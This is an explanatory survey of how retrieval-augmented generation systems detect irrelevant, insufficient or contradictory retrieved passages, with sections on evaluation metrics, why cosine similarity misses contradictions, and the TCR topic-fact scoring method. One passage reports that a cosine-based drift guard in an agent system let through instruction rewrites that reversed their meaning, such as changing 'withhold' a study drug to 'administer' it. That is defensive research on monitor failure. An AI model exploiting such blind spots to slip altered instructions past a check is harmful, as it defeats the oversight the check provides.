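# Detecting Conflicting or Irrelevant Retrieved Passages Before a Language Model Answers

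## What can be wrong with retrieved passages, and how a check before generation works

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component has just fetched. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date and doesn't include an organisation's private documents. Retrieval gets around both limits, but it also makes the answer depend on the fetched passages, some of which will be useless, outdated or wrong. Researchers have therefore built detectors that examine the passages and flag problems before the model answers.

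### From question to answer

Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey of the field, divides a RAG system into three modules. A query encoder turns the question into a form the search can use. A retriever ranks the documents in a collection and returns the best *k* of them. The generator, which is the language model, then writes an answer from the question and those *k* passages. In symbols, with *x* for the question, *d*ᵢ for the *i*-th passage and *y* for the answer:

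P(y | x) ≈ Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ P(y | x, dᵢ) · P(dᵢ | x)

The first factor is the chance that the generator writes *y* after reading the passage, and the second is the passage's relevance according to the retriever. If a system applied this formula directly, a passage with a low relevance score would have little influence on the answer. Many systems use a cruder method, pasting the top *k* passages into one prompt for the generator to read together. They use the relevance scores to choose the passages and then discard the scores, so the fifth-best passage appears as plain text beside the best one.

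*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a typical retrieval-augmented system, which answers questions about PDF files that users upload. It cuts each file into chunks of at most 1,000 characters, retrieves 20 candidate chunks for a question, reorders them with a second model and passes the top five to the generator. No step compares the chunks with each other. If a company uploads both this year's and last year's product specifications, both match a question about the product about equally well, and both may reach the prompt.

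### Five passages and their faults

*Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) uses the question "What is the tallest building in the world?" to illustrate how imperfect retrieval affects a generator. Suppose a retriever returns these five passages for that question.

| Where it comes from | Text | Its relation to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia, 2024 | The Burj Khalifa in Dubai, 828 metres high, has been the tallest building in the world since 2010. | Supports the right answer |
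| Finance glossary | A building society is a financial institution that its members own. | Off topic |
| Travel guide, 2024 | Merdeka 118 in Kuala Lumpur is the second-tallest building in the world. | On topic, no answer |
| Blog, 2024 | Shanghai Tower, at 632 metres, is the tallest building in the world. | A different answer, and a false one |
| News report, 2006 | Taipei 101 is the tallest building in the world. | Outdated |

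The building-society passage is **irrelevant**. It shares a word with the question and nothing else, and a competent generator will probably pass over it.

The Merdeka passage is more dangerous. A **distracting passage** resembles the question, does not contain the answer and can lead the generator astray, here perhaps into answering "Merdeka 118". Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a number. They give a model the question *q* and one irrelevant passage *p*, tell it to answer from the passage and to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage holds no answer, and define

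DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If a model would decline to answer with probability 0.3, the passage's distracting effect is 0.7. The score depends on the passage, the question and the model, although scores for the same passages correlated highly across the models they tried. Their findings suggest that better search may not solve the problem. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting than those lower down, and adding a second ranking model raised the average distracting effect in the top positions. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage ranks high only if it misleads the ranking, and passages that do so tend to mislead the generator too.

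**Insufficiency** is a fault of the whole set. For example, no reader could work out the tallest building from the building-society and Merdeka passages alone. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a set of passages sufficient if together they contain enough to support a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. The Shanghai passage alone would therefore count as sufficient, even though the answer it supports is false. This definition suits a detector that runs before the answer, because it has no correct answer to compare against. Insufficient sets are common. Park and Lee fetched the top five Wikipedia passages for questions from four standard collections and found that for 24% to 35% of the questions, depending on the collection, none of the five contained the answer string. String matching is a rough test, since a passage can mention the Burj Khalifa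 without giving its rank.

An **inter-passage conflict** exists when two passages support incompatible answers to the same question. The Burj Khalifa, Shanghai and Taipei passages all conflict with one another, which makes three conflicting pairs. The Merdeka passage conflicts with none of them, because a claim about the second-tallest building is compatible with any claim about the tallest. The scoring instructions in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) require the judge to leave the conflict score empty, rather than record agreement, unless at least two documents make a checkable claim about the same fact. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that Google Search returned conflicting passages even for unambiguous questions, about a quarter of those in its dataset. The questions with conflicting passages had 2.47 distinct answers on average.

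The reason for a disagreement affects what a system should do about it. The Taipei passage was true in 2006, and the Shanghai passage was never true. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sort search results into five types, each with its own proper response:

- no conflict: answer plainly;
- complementary information, where several answers can all be right ("CI" in police work can mean confidential informant or circle inspector): combine them;
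- conflicting opinions or research outcomes: report the debate neutrally;
- outdated information: prefer the newest source;
- misinformation: disregard the unreliable source.

Expert annotators applied these labels to 458 queries. They found 62 cases of outdated information and only five of misinformation. The researchers had picked queries likely to cause conflict, so the counts don't show how often each type occurs on the web. However, the researchers suspect that misinformation is rare among top search results.

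A **context-memory conflict** arises when a retrieved passage contradicts what the generator would answer without any passage. The same passage can conflict with one model and not another. Any recent model will very likely answer "Burj Khalifa" unaided, so the Shanghai and Taipei passages contradict its memory. For a model whose training text ended in 2008, the encyclopedia passage would be the contradicting one, and it would be right. Detecting such a conflict therefore doesn't show which side is wrong. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces these conflicts to changes over time, misinformation in documents and misleading prompts. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes a third kind, the intra-memory conflict, in which a model answers the same question differently when someone rewords it. A check on passages can't find this kind because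 no passage is involved.

A straightforward way to look for a context-memory conflict is to have the generator answer once without the passages and once with them, then compare the answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *ConflictRAG* and report 81% accuracy on a sample of 100 cases. The method misses a conflict when the generator ignores a contradicting passage and repeats its answer from memory, because the two answers then match.

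### What the passages can answer and what the model can answer

**Answerability** and **self-answerability** sound alike but need separate detectors. Answerability is whether the given passages contain the information needed to answer the question. Self-answerability is how likely the generator is to answer correctly from memory. If the passage on building societies is the only one left, the tallest-building question is unanswerable from the text but still easy for almost any model to answer from memory. If the question is about yesterday's closing price of gold and the passage is a market report, the text contains the answer, but the question is hard for almost any model to answer from memory.

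The literature does not always distinguish answerability from self-answerability. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied answerability by giving models a question and a passage and testing whether the models' internal states indicated that the passage lacked the answer. Ye and colleagues credit their method to Slobodkin and colleagues, but their score measures self-answerability. They write it as a function of the question alone and describe it as a gauge of confidence in the model's memory.

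*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced an early and influential measure of whether a model can answer a question by itself. It trained models to output P(IK), the "probability that I know", before answering. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it knows the answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) gave several models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked each model whether it knew the answer. GPT 5.2 said yes to 92.6% of the questions, and got 12.3% of those wrong. A no was much less informative than a yes. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it did not know, its answer was correct 81.8% of the time. On these questions, a system that searched only when the model said it did not know would mostly search when it didn't need to.

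Commercial assistants already use something like self-answerability to decide whether to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested this in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* with 200 questions about widely known facts and 200 about news from after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the questions about known facts. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and often declined to answer instead. The good results of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast depended partly on wording, as both searched less reliably when a news question had no cue such as a year or the word "recent".

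A system that measures only one of the two properties will make avoidable mistakes. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time even when the passages were insufficient, so declining to answer whenever they were insufficient would have lost many correct answers.

### The general form of a detector

Almost every detector takes an input, computes a score, compares the score with a threshold and triggers an action.

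A relevance check takes the question and one passage, a contradiction check takes two passages and usually the question, and a sufficiency check takes the question and the whole set of passages. Five passages therefore need five relevance checks, one sufficiency check and 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 contradiction checks. Twenty passages have 190 pairs, so many conflict detectors first run a filter that uses little compute, then run a more compute-intensive model on the remaining pairs.

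The usual actions are to drop a passage, warn the reader, search again, or abstain, meaning that the system declines to answer. Dropping the building-society passage does no harm. When the set is insufficient, dropping passages doesn't help because the missing fact was never there, so only a new search or an abstention makes sense. A conflict is harder to handle, because detecting that the Burj Khalifa and Shanghai passages are incompatible doesn't show which one to drop.

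Zahweh and colleagues leave that decision to a person. When a user uploads a file, their system compares each new chunk with the 30 most similar stored chunks, keeps those from other files whose similarity exceeds 0.55, and sends each remaining pair to a language model that looks for a contradiction. If the model finds one, the new chunk stays out of the collection until the user chooses to keep the old text, the new text or both, or writes a replacement. The system checks again at question time, on the five best chunks, but only attaches a warning to the answer. This difference is sensible because a new chunk can wait for the user's decision, while a reader is already waiting for the answer. Filtering at upload also keeps the number of model calls manageable. In a test with 860 chunks, only 617 of about 369,000 possible pairs reached the model.

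A check at upload can detect contradictions between documents, but it cannot measure relevance or sufficiency because no question exists yet. In the running example, it could have caught the Taipei passage in 2010, when the first text about the Burj Khalifa was uploaded.

The threshold sets the balance between missed faults and false alarms, but only if the detector's confidence scores are spread out. Zahweh and colleagues set theirs low, accepting any reported conflict with a confidence above 0.40, because a false alarm only requires one extra decision from the user, while a miss lets a contradiction into the collection unnoticed. The threshold had no effect on two sets of test sentences, where every conflict verdict had a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99.

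Where the scores do spread out, a threshold can also decide which model judges each query. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested 11 small, fast models on the five types of Cattan and colleagues. These models return a probability for each label, and they chose the right label for 50% to 67% of queries, against 70% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger general model. When Gemini took over the quarter of queries on which a small model was least confident, eight of the 11 combinations were statistically level with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. Even at the best of these accuracies, nearly a third of queries get a wrong label, which may lead to a wrong response.

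### The tools that produce the score

An **embedding** is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, that represents a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. **Cosine similarity** compares two embeddings, *u* and *v*, by the cosine of the angle between them: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This tool needs the least computation because the system can compute the embeddings of a whole collection in advance.

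A **cross-encoder** is a model that reads two texts together, usually the question and a passage, and outputs one score for the pair. It can therefore compare particular words in one text with words in the other, but it must run separately for every pair.

**Natural language inference** (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world" contradicts "Shanghai Tower is the tallest building in the world" and is neutral towards a definition of "building society".

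An **LLM judge** is a general language model prompted to give a label such as "conflict" or "sufficient". Zahweh and colleagues use one to check new uploads. They give it eight worked examples and tell it to find claims about the same entity, measure and period before deciding whether they disagree.

A **probe** is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, rather than text. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 800 labelled cases to predict whether the passage could answer the question, using the final-layer activations at the first word-piece of the model's answer. Probes need access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally do not give.

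### Measuring a detector

Zahweh and colleagues report enough figures for the 617 chunk pairs in their upload test to reconstruct the whole confusion matrix, the table that compares the detector's predictions with the true labels.

| | Detector raised an alarm | Detector stayed silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair really conflicts | 174 | 47 | 221 |
| Pair does not conflict | 9 | 387 | 396 |
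| Total | 183 | 434 | 617 |

**Precision** is the share of alarms that are right, here 174 / 183 = 95.1%. **Recall** is the share of real faults that the detector catches, here 174 / 221 = 78.7%. **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 86.1%. The harmonic mean is pulled toward the lower figure, so a high F1 requires both high precision and high recall.

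The **false-negative rate** is the share of real faults that the check misses, 47 / 221 = 21.3%, which equals one minus recall. The **false-positive rate** is the share of sound cases that set off an alarm, 9 / 396 = 2.3%. It is easy to confuse with one minus precision, which has the same numerator, 9, but divides by the number of alarms.

A detector's precision depends on how common the fault is. Conflicts made up 36% of the pairs in this test, and precision was 95%. If only 2% of 10,000 pairs conflicted, the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would catch about 157 of the 200 conflicts and raise about 223 false alarms among the other 9,800 pairs. Its precision would fall to about 41%. Precision measured on a test set with many faults therefore overstates the detector's precision in ordinary use if faults are rarer there.

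All these numbers also depend on the threshold, but **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that the detector scores a random faulty case above a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ordering. Suppose three conflicting pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two sound pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. The conflicting pair scores higher in five of the six possible comparisons, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales, but it does not supply a threshold. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly if someone sets its threshold on one kind of document and then uses it on another.

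## What cosine similarity can and cannot tell about a passage

Cosine similarity is the detector that takes the least extra computation, because a RAG system's retriever already uses it. Developers also use this score to judge whether a passage is relevant, whether two passages repeat each other, and whether a rewritten text still means the same thing. Cosine works well for finding texts on the same subject, but it is a poor guide to whether those texts agree. In the tallest-building example, the Burj Khalifa, Shanghai and Taipei passages all match the question closely, because the question mentions a tallest building without naming it.

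### Why a reversal can score higher than a restatement

Embedding models learn what a word means from the words around it. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so they tend to get similar vectors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) shows this with MPNet, a widely used embedding model, which gave "Global warming is real" a cosine of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its simple negation and with a paraphrase that human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase got cosines of 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation got 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher on eight models and tied on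 the ninth.

The way people write adds to the problem, because reversing a sentence usually takes one small edit, while restating it in fresh words changes most of it. The Jaccard index measures word overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Adding "not" to "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world" produces a sentence whose Jaccard index with the original is 8/9, or 0.89. The faithful restatement "No tower on Earth is higher than the Burj Khalifa" has an index of only 4/14, or 0.29, with the original. Frias (2026) found average indices of about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an audit of cosine thresholds in working software.

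*SparseCL* (Xu, Lin et al., 2024) gives a more general reason why cosine cannot represent contradiction. Two texts that are both very close to a third must be close to each other, but two texts that both contradict a third may not contradict each other. If A and C each have a cosine of 0.95 with B, their cosine with each other must be at least 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805. In an example from *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026), "The town had 1,200 residents in 2010" and "In 2010, the town's population was 1,200" both contradict "The town had 1,400 residents in 2010", but they do not contradict each other. If a high cosine meant contradiction, the first two would count as contradicting because both would be close to the third. A low cosine can't mean contradiction either, because unrelated texts also have low cosines.

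Banerjee and Usbeck then tested this on real Wikipedia revisions. Each query paraphrased one sentence, and the collection held both that sentence and a version with a changed fact. Cosine ranked the contradicting version above the original for only 1.2% of queries. It therefore failed at finding contradictions, but the sentence that agreed with the query almost always scored at least as high. Cosine does register a changed fact when everything else stays the same. It goes wrong when a system has to compare an edited sentence with a reworded one, or judge a single score without another to compare it with.

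### The audit of similarity thresholds

Frias built a test that varies wording and meaning separately. Each item pairs one sentence, the anchor, with four variants. The table illustrates the design with the anchor "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world."

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The Burj Khalifa is the world's tallest building. | No tower on Earth is higher than the Burj Khalifa. |
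| Opposite meaning | The Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building in the world. | Some other skyscraper rises above Dubai's highest tower. |

Frias tested nine configurations of seven encoders, the models that produce embeddings, on 80 pairs of real items. The items were hypotheses and instructions, with ten anchors of each kind and 10 pairs of each kind for every combination of close or distant wording and same or opposite meaning. Cosine similarity separated close from distant wording with an AUROC of 0.975 to 1.000. Among pairs with similar amounts of shared wording, it separated same from opposite meaning with an AUROC of only 0.440 to 0.815. The wording result depends partly on how far apart Frias set the two levels of overlap, and its AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.93 with a narrower gap.

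Frias also audited a working agent system with a drift guard, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine falls below 0.60. Frias gave the guard 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it raised no alarm because the lowest cosine among them was 0.832. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to an instruction to administer the drug, and the pair had a cosine of 0.9608. A stricter threshold would not have helped much, because 15 faithful rewrites scored in the same range, between 0.869 and 0.993. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test answers, gave a balanced accuracy of no more than 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faulty and sound cases, so guessing gives 0.5.

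The guard did worse on changed quantities and weakened obligations than on negation. Its AUROC on the two sets of rewrites was about 0.43 and 0.44 for negated instructions, 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities, and 0.000 and 0.125 for rewrites that weakened "must" to "should". An AUROC near zero means that the altered instructions looked more like the originals than the faithful rewrites did. The result for quantities is the most worrying for retrieval because, when Banerjee and Usbeck classified the edits behind their Wikipedia test queries, 61% involved a changed number and only 1% an added or removed negation.

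The audit has only 10 pairs per cell, so the confidence intervals for most individual results include chance performance. One language model generated the pairs and one annotator labelled them. The texts are short commands and hypotheses, not retrieved passages, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. The broad pattern is better supported than any single encoder's score, partly because research on search engines shows something similar with longer texts.

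NevIR is a test set of paired passages that are nearly identical but differ by a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, one for each passage, and a system scores only if it ranks the right passage first both times. Guessing gives 25%, and ranking the same passage first for both questions gives zero. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models that embed questions and passages separately. Fifteen scored between 6.5% and 22.6%, below guessing, and the best reached 39.0%. The language model o3-mini, which read the question and both passages together, reached 77.3%.

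Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Is Not Position*, tested a full search system that combined embeddings with keyword matching on the NevIR pairs. It ranked the right passage above the nearly identical wrong one for 52.30% of questions, and got both questions right in only 10.79% of pairs. The two passages had average ranks of 4.0 and 4.2, and both were in the top 10 for 93% of questions, so a language model given ten passages would usually receive both.

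Cosine similarity also has trouble separating arguments for a claim from arguments against it. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) instructed embedding models to find arguments on one side of a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Adding a model that read the claim and argument together lowered this only to 38.5%, so reading them together is not enough if the model has learned to score arguments by topic.

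### When a filter removes the conflict

The most important result for RAG in Frias's audit is that a filter meant to remove duplicates can also remove passages that disagree. Document collections often hold several near-copies of the same text, which take up room in the prompt that other passages could use. Some systems therefore run a redundancy filter, which drops a passage whose embedding is very close to another's. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes such a filter with a default threshold of 0.95. Frias tested it at that default on texts that disagreed, and it silently dropped the disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time.

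In the earlier example of the company with two years' product specifications, suppose the two passages are identical except that one gives a maximum load of 200 kilograms and the other gives 250. The filter deletes one of them, but cosine similarity can't show which is current. The generator then receives a single figure with no sign of the conflict. A contradiction detector that runs after the filter will miss the conflict however accurate it is, because only one passage remains. High similarity is useful for choosing which pairs to examine more closely, as in the upload check of Zahweh and colleagues, but here the filter removes one passage from each of those pairs. A system that needs both steps should look for contradictions before filtering.

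The risk is probably greatest for versions of the same document. The Burj Khalifa and Shanghai passages come from different writers and share less wording, so a threshold of 0.95 would probably keep both.

Removing only exact copies would be safer, but it would leave much of the repetition in place. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) found that filters based on embeddings or named entities removed redundancy much more effectively than methods that look for near-exact copies. According to the paper, filtering may also remove informative variants of the same content. The study measured indexing and retrieval, not final answers, so it doesn't show how often losing a variant leads to a wrong answer.

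### How a test set can turn the result upside down

An obvious way to build a test set for a conflict detector is to negate some sentences to make contradictions and rewrite others to make agreements. The contradictions will then share most of their wording with the originals, and the agreements will share very little. Frias simulated this by keeping only two cells of the balanced design, the opposites with close wording and the agreements with distant wording. Cosine's AUROC as a measure of agreement was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of encoder configuration and task, meaning that every contradiction had a higher cosine similarity than every agreement. It was at most 0.040 in the other five.

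A detector that treated a high cosine as evidence of contradiction would be nearly perfect on this test set, but in ordinary use it would report every duplicate as a conflict.

When Frias compared total reversals with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original, the two best encoders told them apart with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Some embeddings therefore do carry information about meaning, though in 10 of the 18 such comparisons the result was not clearly better than guessing. Differences in shared wording misled Frias twice during the study. An early comparison seemed to show that reversing a sentence moved its embedding less than restating it did, in 180 of 180 cases. With shared wording held constant, reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

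The same confusion probably affects older findings. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues reported that negated pairs and pairs with an antonym had higher average cosines than pairs that experts rated as highly similar, on all six models they tried. One model averaged 0.967 for negated pairs and 0.706 for similar ones. The three groups held only 13, 7 and 11 pairs, and the researchers had not matched them for wording. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) introduced 6,000 sentence pairs that all share much of their wording, because earlier tests of sentence encoders had mainly used pairs that share little.

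Besides shared wording, a detector can use writing style as a shortcut. In two standard test sets for contradiction search, GPT-4 wrote both the paraphrases and the contradictions, and Banerjee and Usbeck found that the contradictions had a recognisable style. They replaced the part of each query that their detector had learned to use with an average over all queries, so that part of the detector could respond only to the passage. On these two sets and a third, made up of debate arguments, the detector kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over plain cosine. A high score on such a set is therefore weak evidence that a detector compares the query with the passage.

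### Why no fixed threshold works

Any cosine threshold low enough to accept the global-warming restatement, which scores 0.78, also accepts "Global warming is a hoax", which scores 0.81. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states the general rule that any threshold that accepts a right match also accepts every wrong match that scores at least as high.

Semantic caches store past answers and reuse one when a new question is close enough to an old one. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured the effect of raising a cache's similarity threshold. At 0.80, the error rate was 11.4% on one dataset and 34.3% on another made up of short search queries. At 0.99, the error rates fell to 2.68% and 1.37%, mainly because the cache accepted far fewer matches. The share of questions it could answer fell from 99.7% to 36.1% on the first dataset and from 85.6% to 10.9% on the second.

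The same cosine threshold is also stricter for some encoders than for others. Cao found that most models produced cosines between 0.2 and 0.8 for sentence pairs that human raters had scored at 0.2 or less for similarity, while the E5 family produced cosines between 0.6 and 1 for these pairs. A developer who copies a threshold of 0.8 to a system with a different encoder may therefore unknowingly accept different passages.

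Even for a single encoder, the best threshold depends on how the texts are worded. In Frias's balanced test, the best thresholds for closely worded and distantly worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264. Frias then applied five thresholds from existing software and vendors' advice, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, to every encoder configuration and both tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

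### Repairs that did not carry over

A system can measure shared wording, so it could in principle correct for it. Frias tried this and two other repairs on the two sets of instruction rewrites from the drift-guard test. One set came from the project itself, and the other from a separate writing session with no access to the project's texts or code.

| Repair | Score on the project's own set | Score on the separately written set |
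|---|---|---|
| Replace the encoder with the one that did best in the audit | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Decide from cosine and Jaccard index together | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Replace cosine with an NLI model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

A score of 0.5 in any row is equivalent to guessing. Frias had predicted that the second repair would pass, and it would have seemed to work if tested only on the project's own texts. It failed on the separate set because the link between wording and meaning changed with the writer. In the project's set, faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices of 0.11 to 0.50 with their originals, mostly below those of the harmful edits, which averaged about 0.65. In the separate set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so high overlap no longer indicated a harmful edit.

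The NLI result is less conclusive. The separate set contained only 30 harmful edits and 10 faithful rewrites, and the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC is 0.36 to 0.71, so NLI could still be a moderately useful detector.

A more fundamental fix is to retrain the encoder so that negation changes its embeddings more. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023) did this in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, as did Truong and colleagues later. Both encoders became worse at ordinary retrieval, which is a reason to leave the topic score unchanged and measure factual agreement separately.

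## Separate scores for topic and fact

Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), which Ye and colleagues published in March 2026, gives a passage two similarity scores instead of cosine similarity's single score. The semantic score measures whether two texts are about the same thing, and the factual score measures whether they agree. A third score, self-answerability, estimates whether the generator can answer without the passage. TCR adds all three to the generator's prompt, so it is meant to act on conflicts as well as detect them.

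The design responds directly to the failures of cosine similarity, but its published results are hard to trust. One of the two main results columns seems to be labeled backwards, and the headline gains do not match the table. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, retrained TCR and found that it gave worse answers than the same model with an ordinary prompt.

### Whether the two can come apart

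Ye and colleagues used 5,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact came with a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence. They found that a linear projection of the sentences' embeddings separated the three groups.

A linear projection replaces an embedding with a shorter list of numbers, each a weighted sum of the original ones. Suppose an embedding has ten numbers, nine for the subject of a sentence and one for what it claims. Two contradictory sentences might have the embeddings (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1). Their cosine is 8/10 = 0.8, which looks like a close match. A projection that keeps only the tenth number gives 1 and −1, whose cosine is −1, the lowest possible. Real embeddings spread this information over many numbers, but a weighted sum can still combine it into one.

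*Focus On Facts* (2026) also supports scoring topic and fact separately. It trained a small embedding model on pairs of rewrites, some that kept the facts while changing the words and some that changed a fact while keeping nearly all the words. After training, the embeddings depended more on factual content.

The exploratory test is weaker evidence than its size suggests. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences in TCR's training data, and contradictions from a single model can have a recognisable style, as Banerjee and Usbeck found on other test sets. Banerjee and Usbeck's Wikipedia benchmark would be a stricter test, because both versions of each sentence come from real edits. The researchers made the queries by translating each sentence into German and back, keeping only results that preserved every number and capitalised word. Each sentence appears once as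 the contradiction to find and once as the near-copy to avoid, so learning what contradictions usually look like doesn't help an encoder.

### One loss, two definitions of a match

Both of TCR's encoders learn by contrastive training. Each step takes one sentence, the anchor, and compares it with sentences that should end up close to it (positives) and sentences that should end up far away (negatives). In its usual form the loss is

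L = −log ( Σ_{p ∈ P} e^{sim(a, p)/τ} / Σ_{x ∈ P ∪ N} e^{sim(a, x)/τ} )

where *a* is the anchor, *P* the positives, *N* the negatives and sim the cosine similarity. The temperature τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in cosine.

The two encoders use different sets of positives *P*. For the semantic encoder, the paraphrase and the contradiction are both positives because they share the anchor's topic, and the unrelated sentence is a negative. For the factual encoder, only the paraphrase is a positive, and the contradiction is a negative. "Shanghai Tower is the tallest building in the world" should therefore end up near "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world" in the semantic space and far from it in the factual space.

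Suppose the factual encoder initially gives the anchor a cosine of 0.8 with its paraphrase and 0.9 with its contradiction, a reversal common in ordinary embeddings. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁹) = 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the two cosines to 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

Ye and colleagues print both losses without the negative logarithm, which leaves only the fraction. Minimizing the printed formula would push the fraction down from 0.98 towards 0.27 and train the encoder to place contradictions closer together than paraphrases. This is almost certainly a mistake in the write-up, because an encoder trained that way could hardly detect conflicts. It matters mainly to anyone who reimplements TCR from the paper.

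*One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) also gives each sentence two embeddings, one for what it states and one for what it implies. The choice of topic and fact as the two dimensions is specific to TCR, as is how it uses the scores afterwards.

### From three numbers to a prompt

TCR passes its scores to the generator as **soft tokens**. A language model turns every word-piece of a prompt into a vector before processing it, and a soft token is a vector that goes in at the same point but corresponds to no word. A small trained component maps the semantic, factual and self-answerability scores to 20 such vectors, and training makes the generator's output depend on them. The output can therefore differ between a score of 0.38 and a score of 0.12, which a simpler method, such as a fixed prompt warning that "this passage may conflict with what you know", would not allow. The drawback is that people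 can read the three scores but not the soft tokens, so how the generator uses the scores is as hard to inspect as the rest of the model.

TCR also adjusts how much the signals count using a **signal-to-noise ratio**, which compares the size of a signal with the size of its random variation. A score that averages 0.8 and typically varies by 0.1 has a ratio of 8. One that averages 0.8 and varies by 0.4 has a ratio of 2, and should have less influence because it is less reliable. This weighting doesn't correct for bias. A factual score that is wrong in the same way every time has little noise, so it would get a high weight.

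TCR needs little extra computation. It adds 21 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, about 0.3%, and slows text generation from 28.3 to 26.7 tokens per second.

### The topic-fact plane

The semantic score measures topic and is plotted on the horizontal axis, with the factual score on the vertical. Ye and colleagues count a passage as a conflict when its semantic score is above 0.65 and its factual score is below 0.40, meaning it covers the same topic but disagrees. An off-topic passage isn't a conflict, even if its factual score is low.

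The five passages about the tallest building show how this should work. The table compares each passage with the statement "The Burj Khalifa is the tallest building in the world". The positions are training targets, not measured scores.

| Passage | Topic score | Fact score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia: Burj Khalifa is the tallest | High | High | Agreement |
| Finance glossary: building societies | Low | Not meaningful | Off topic |
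| Travel guide: Merdeka 118 is second-tallest | High | Unclear | Agreement or false alarm |
| Blog: Shanghai Tower is the tallest | High | Low | Conflict |
| News report, 2006: Taipei 101 is the tallest | High | Low | Conflict |

Cosine similarity would have put the encyclopedia, blog and news passages close together, but the plane separates them. The travel guide's Merdeka passage is harder to score because it is compatible with the statement but does not restate it. TCR's encoders were trained only on paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences, and this passage is none of these. Its factual score therefore depends on how the encoder generalises, and if the score is low, TCR will report a conflict that doesn't exist. Distracting passages often state a different but compatible fact on the right topic, as this one does.

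Pham and Tran found a related ambiguity when they labeled each retrieved fact with a number for a language model's confidence in it. Their system's score fell by 1 to 4 points because a low number could mean either that the fact was false or that the model had not learned it.

As with any context-memory conflict, a position on the plane doesn't show whether the passage or the model's memory is right. Ye and colleagues count a case as corrected when the generator gave up a wrong remembered answer because of a correct passage, and as defended when it kept a right answer against a misleading passage. In their plots, both kinds cluster in the same corner, with high topic scores and low fact scores.

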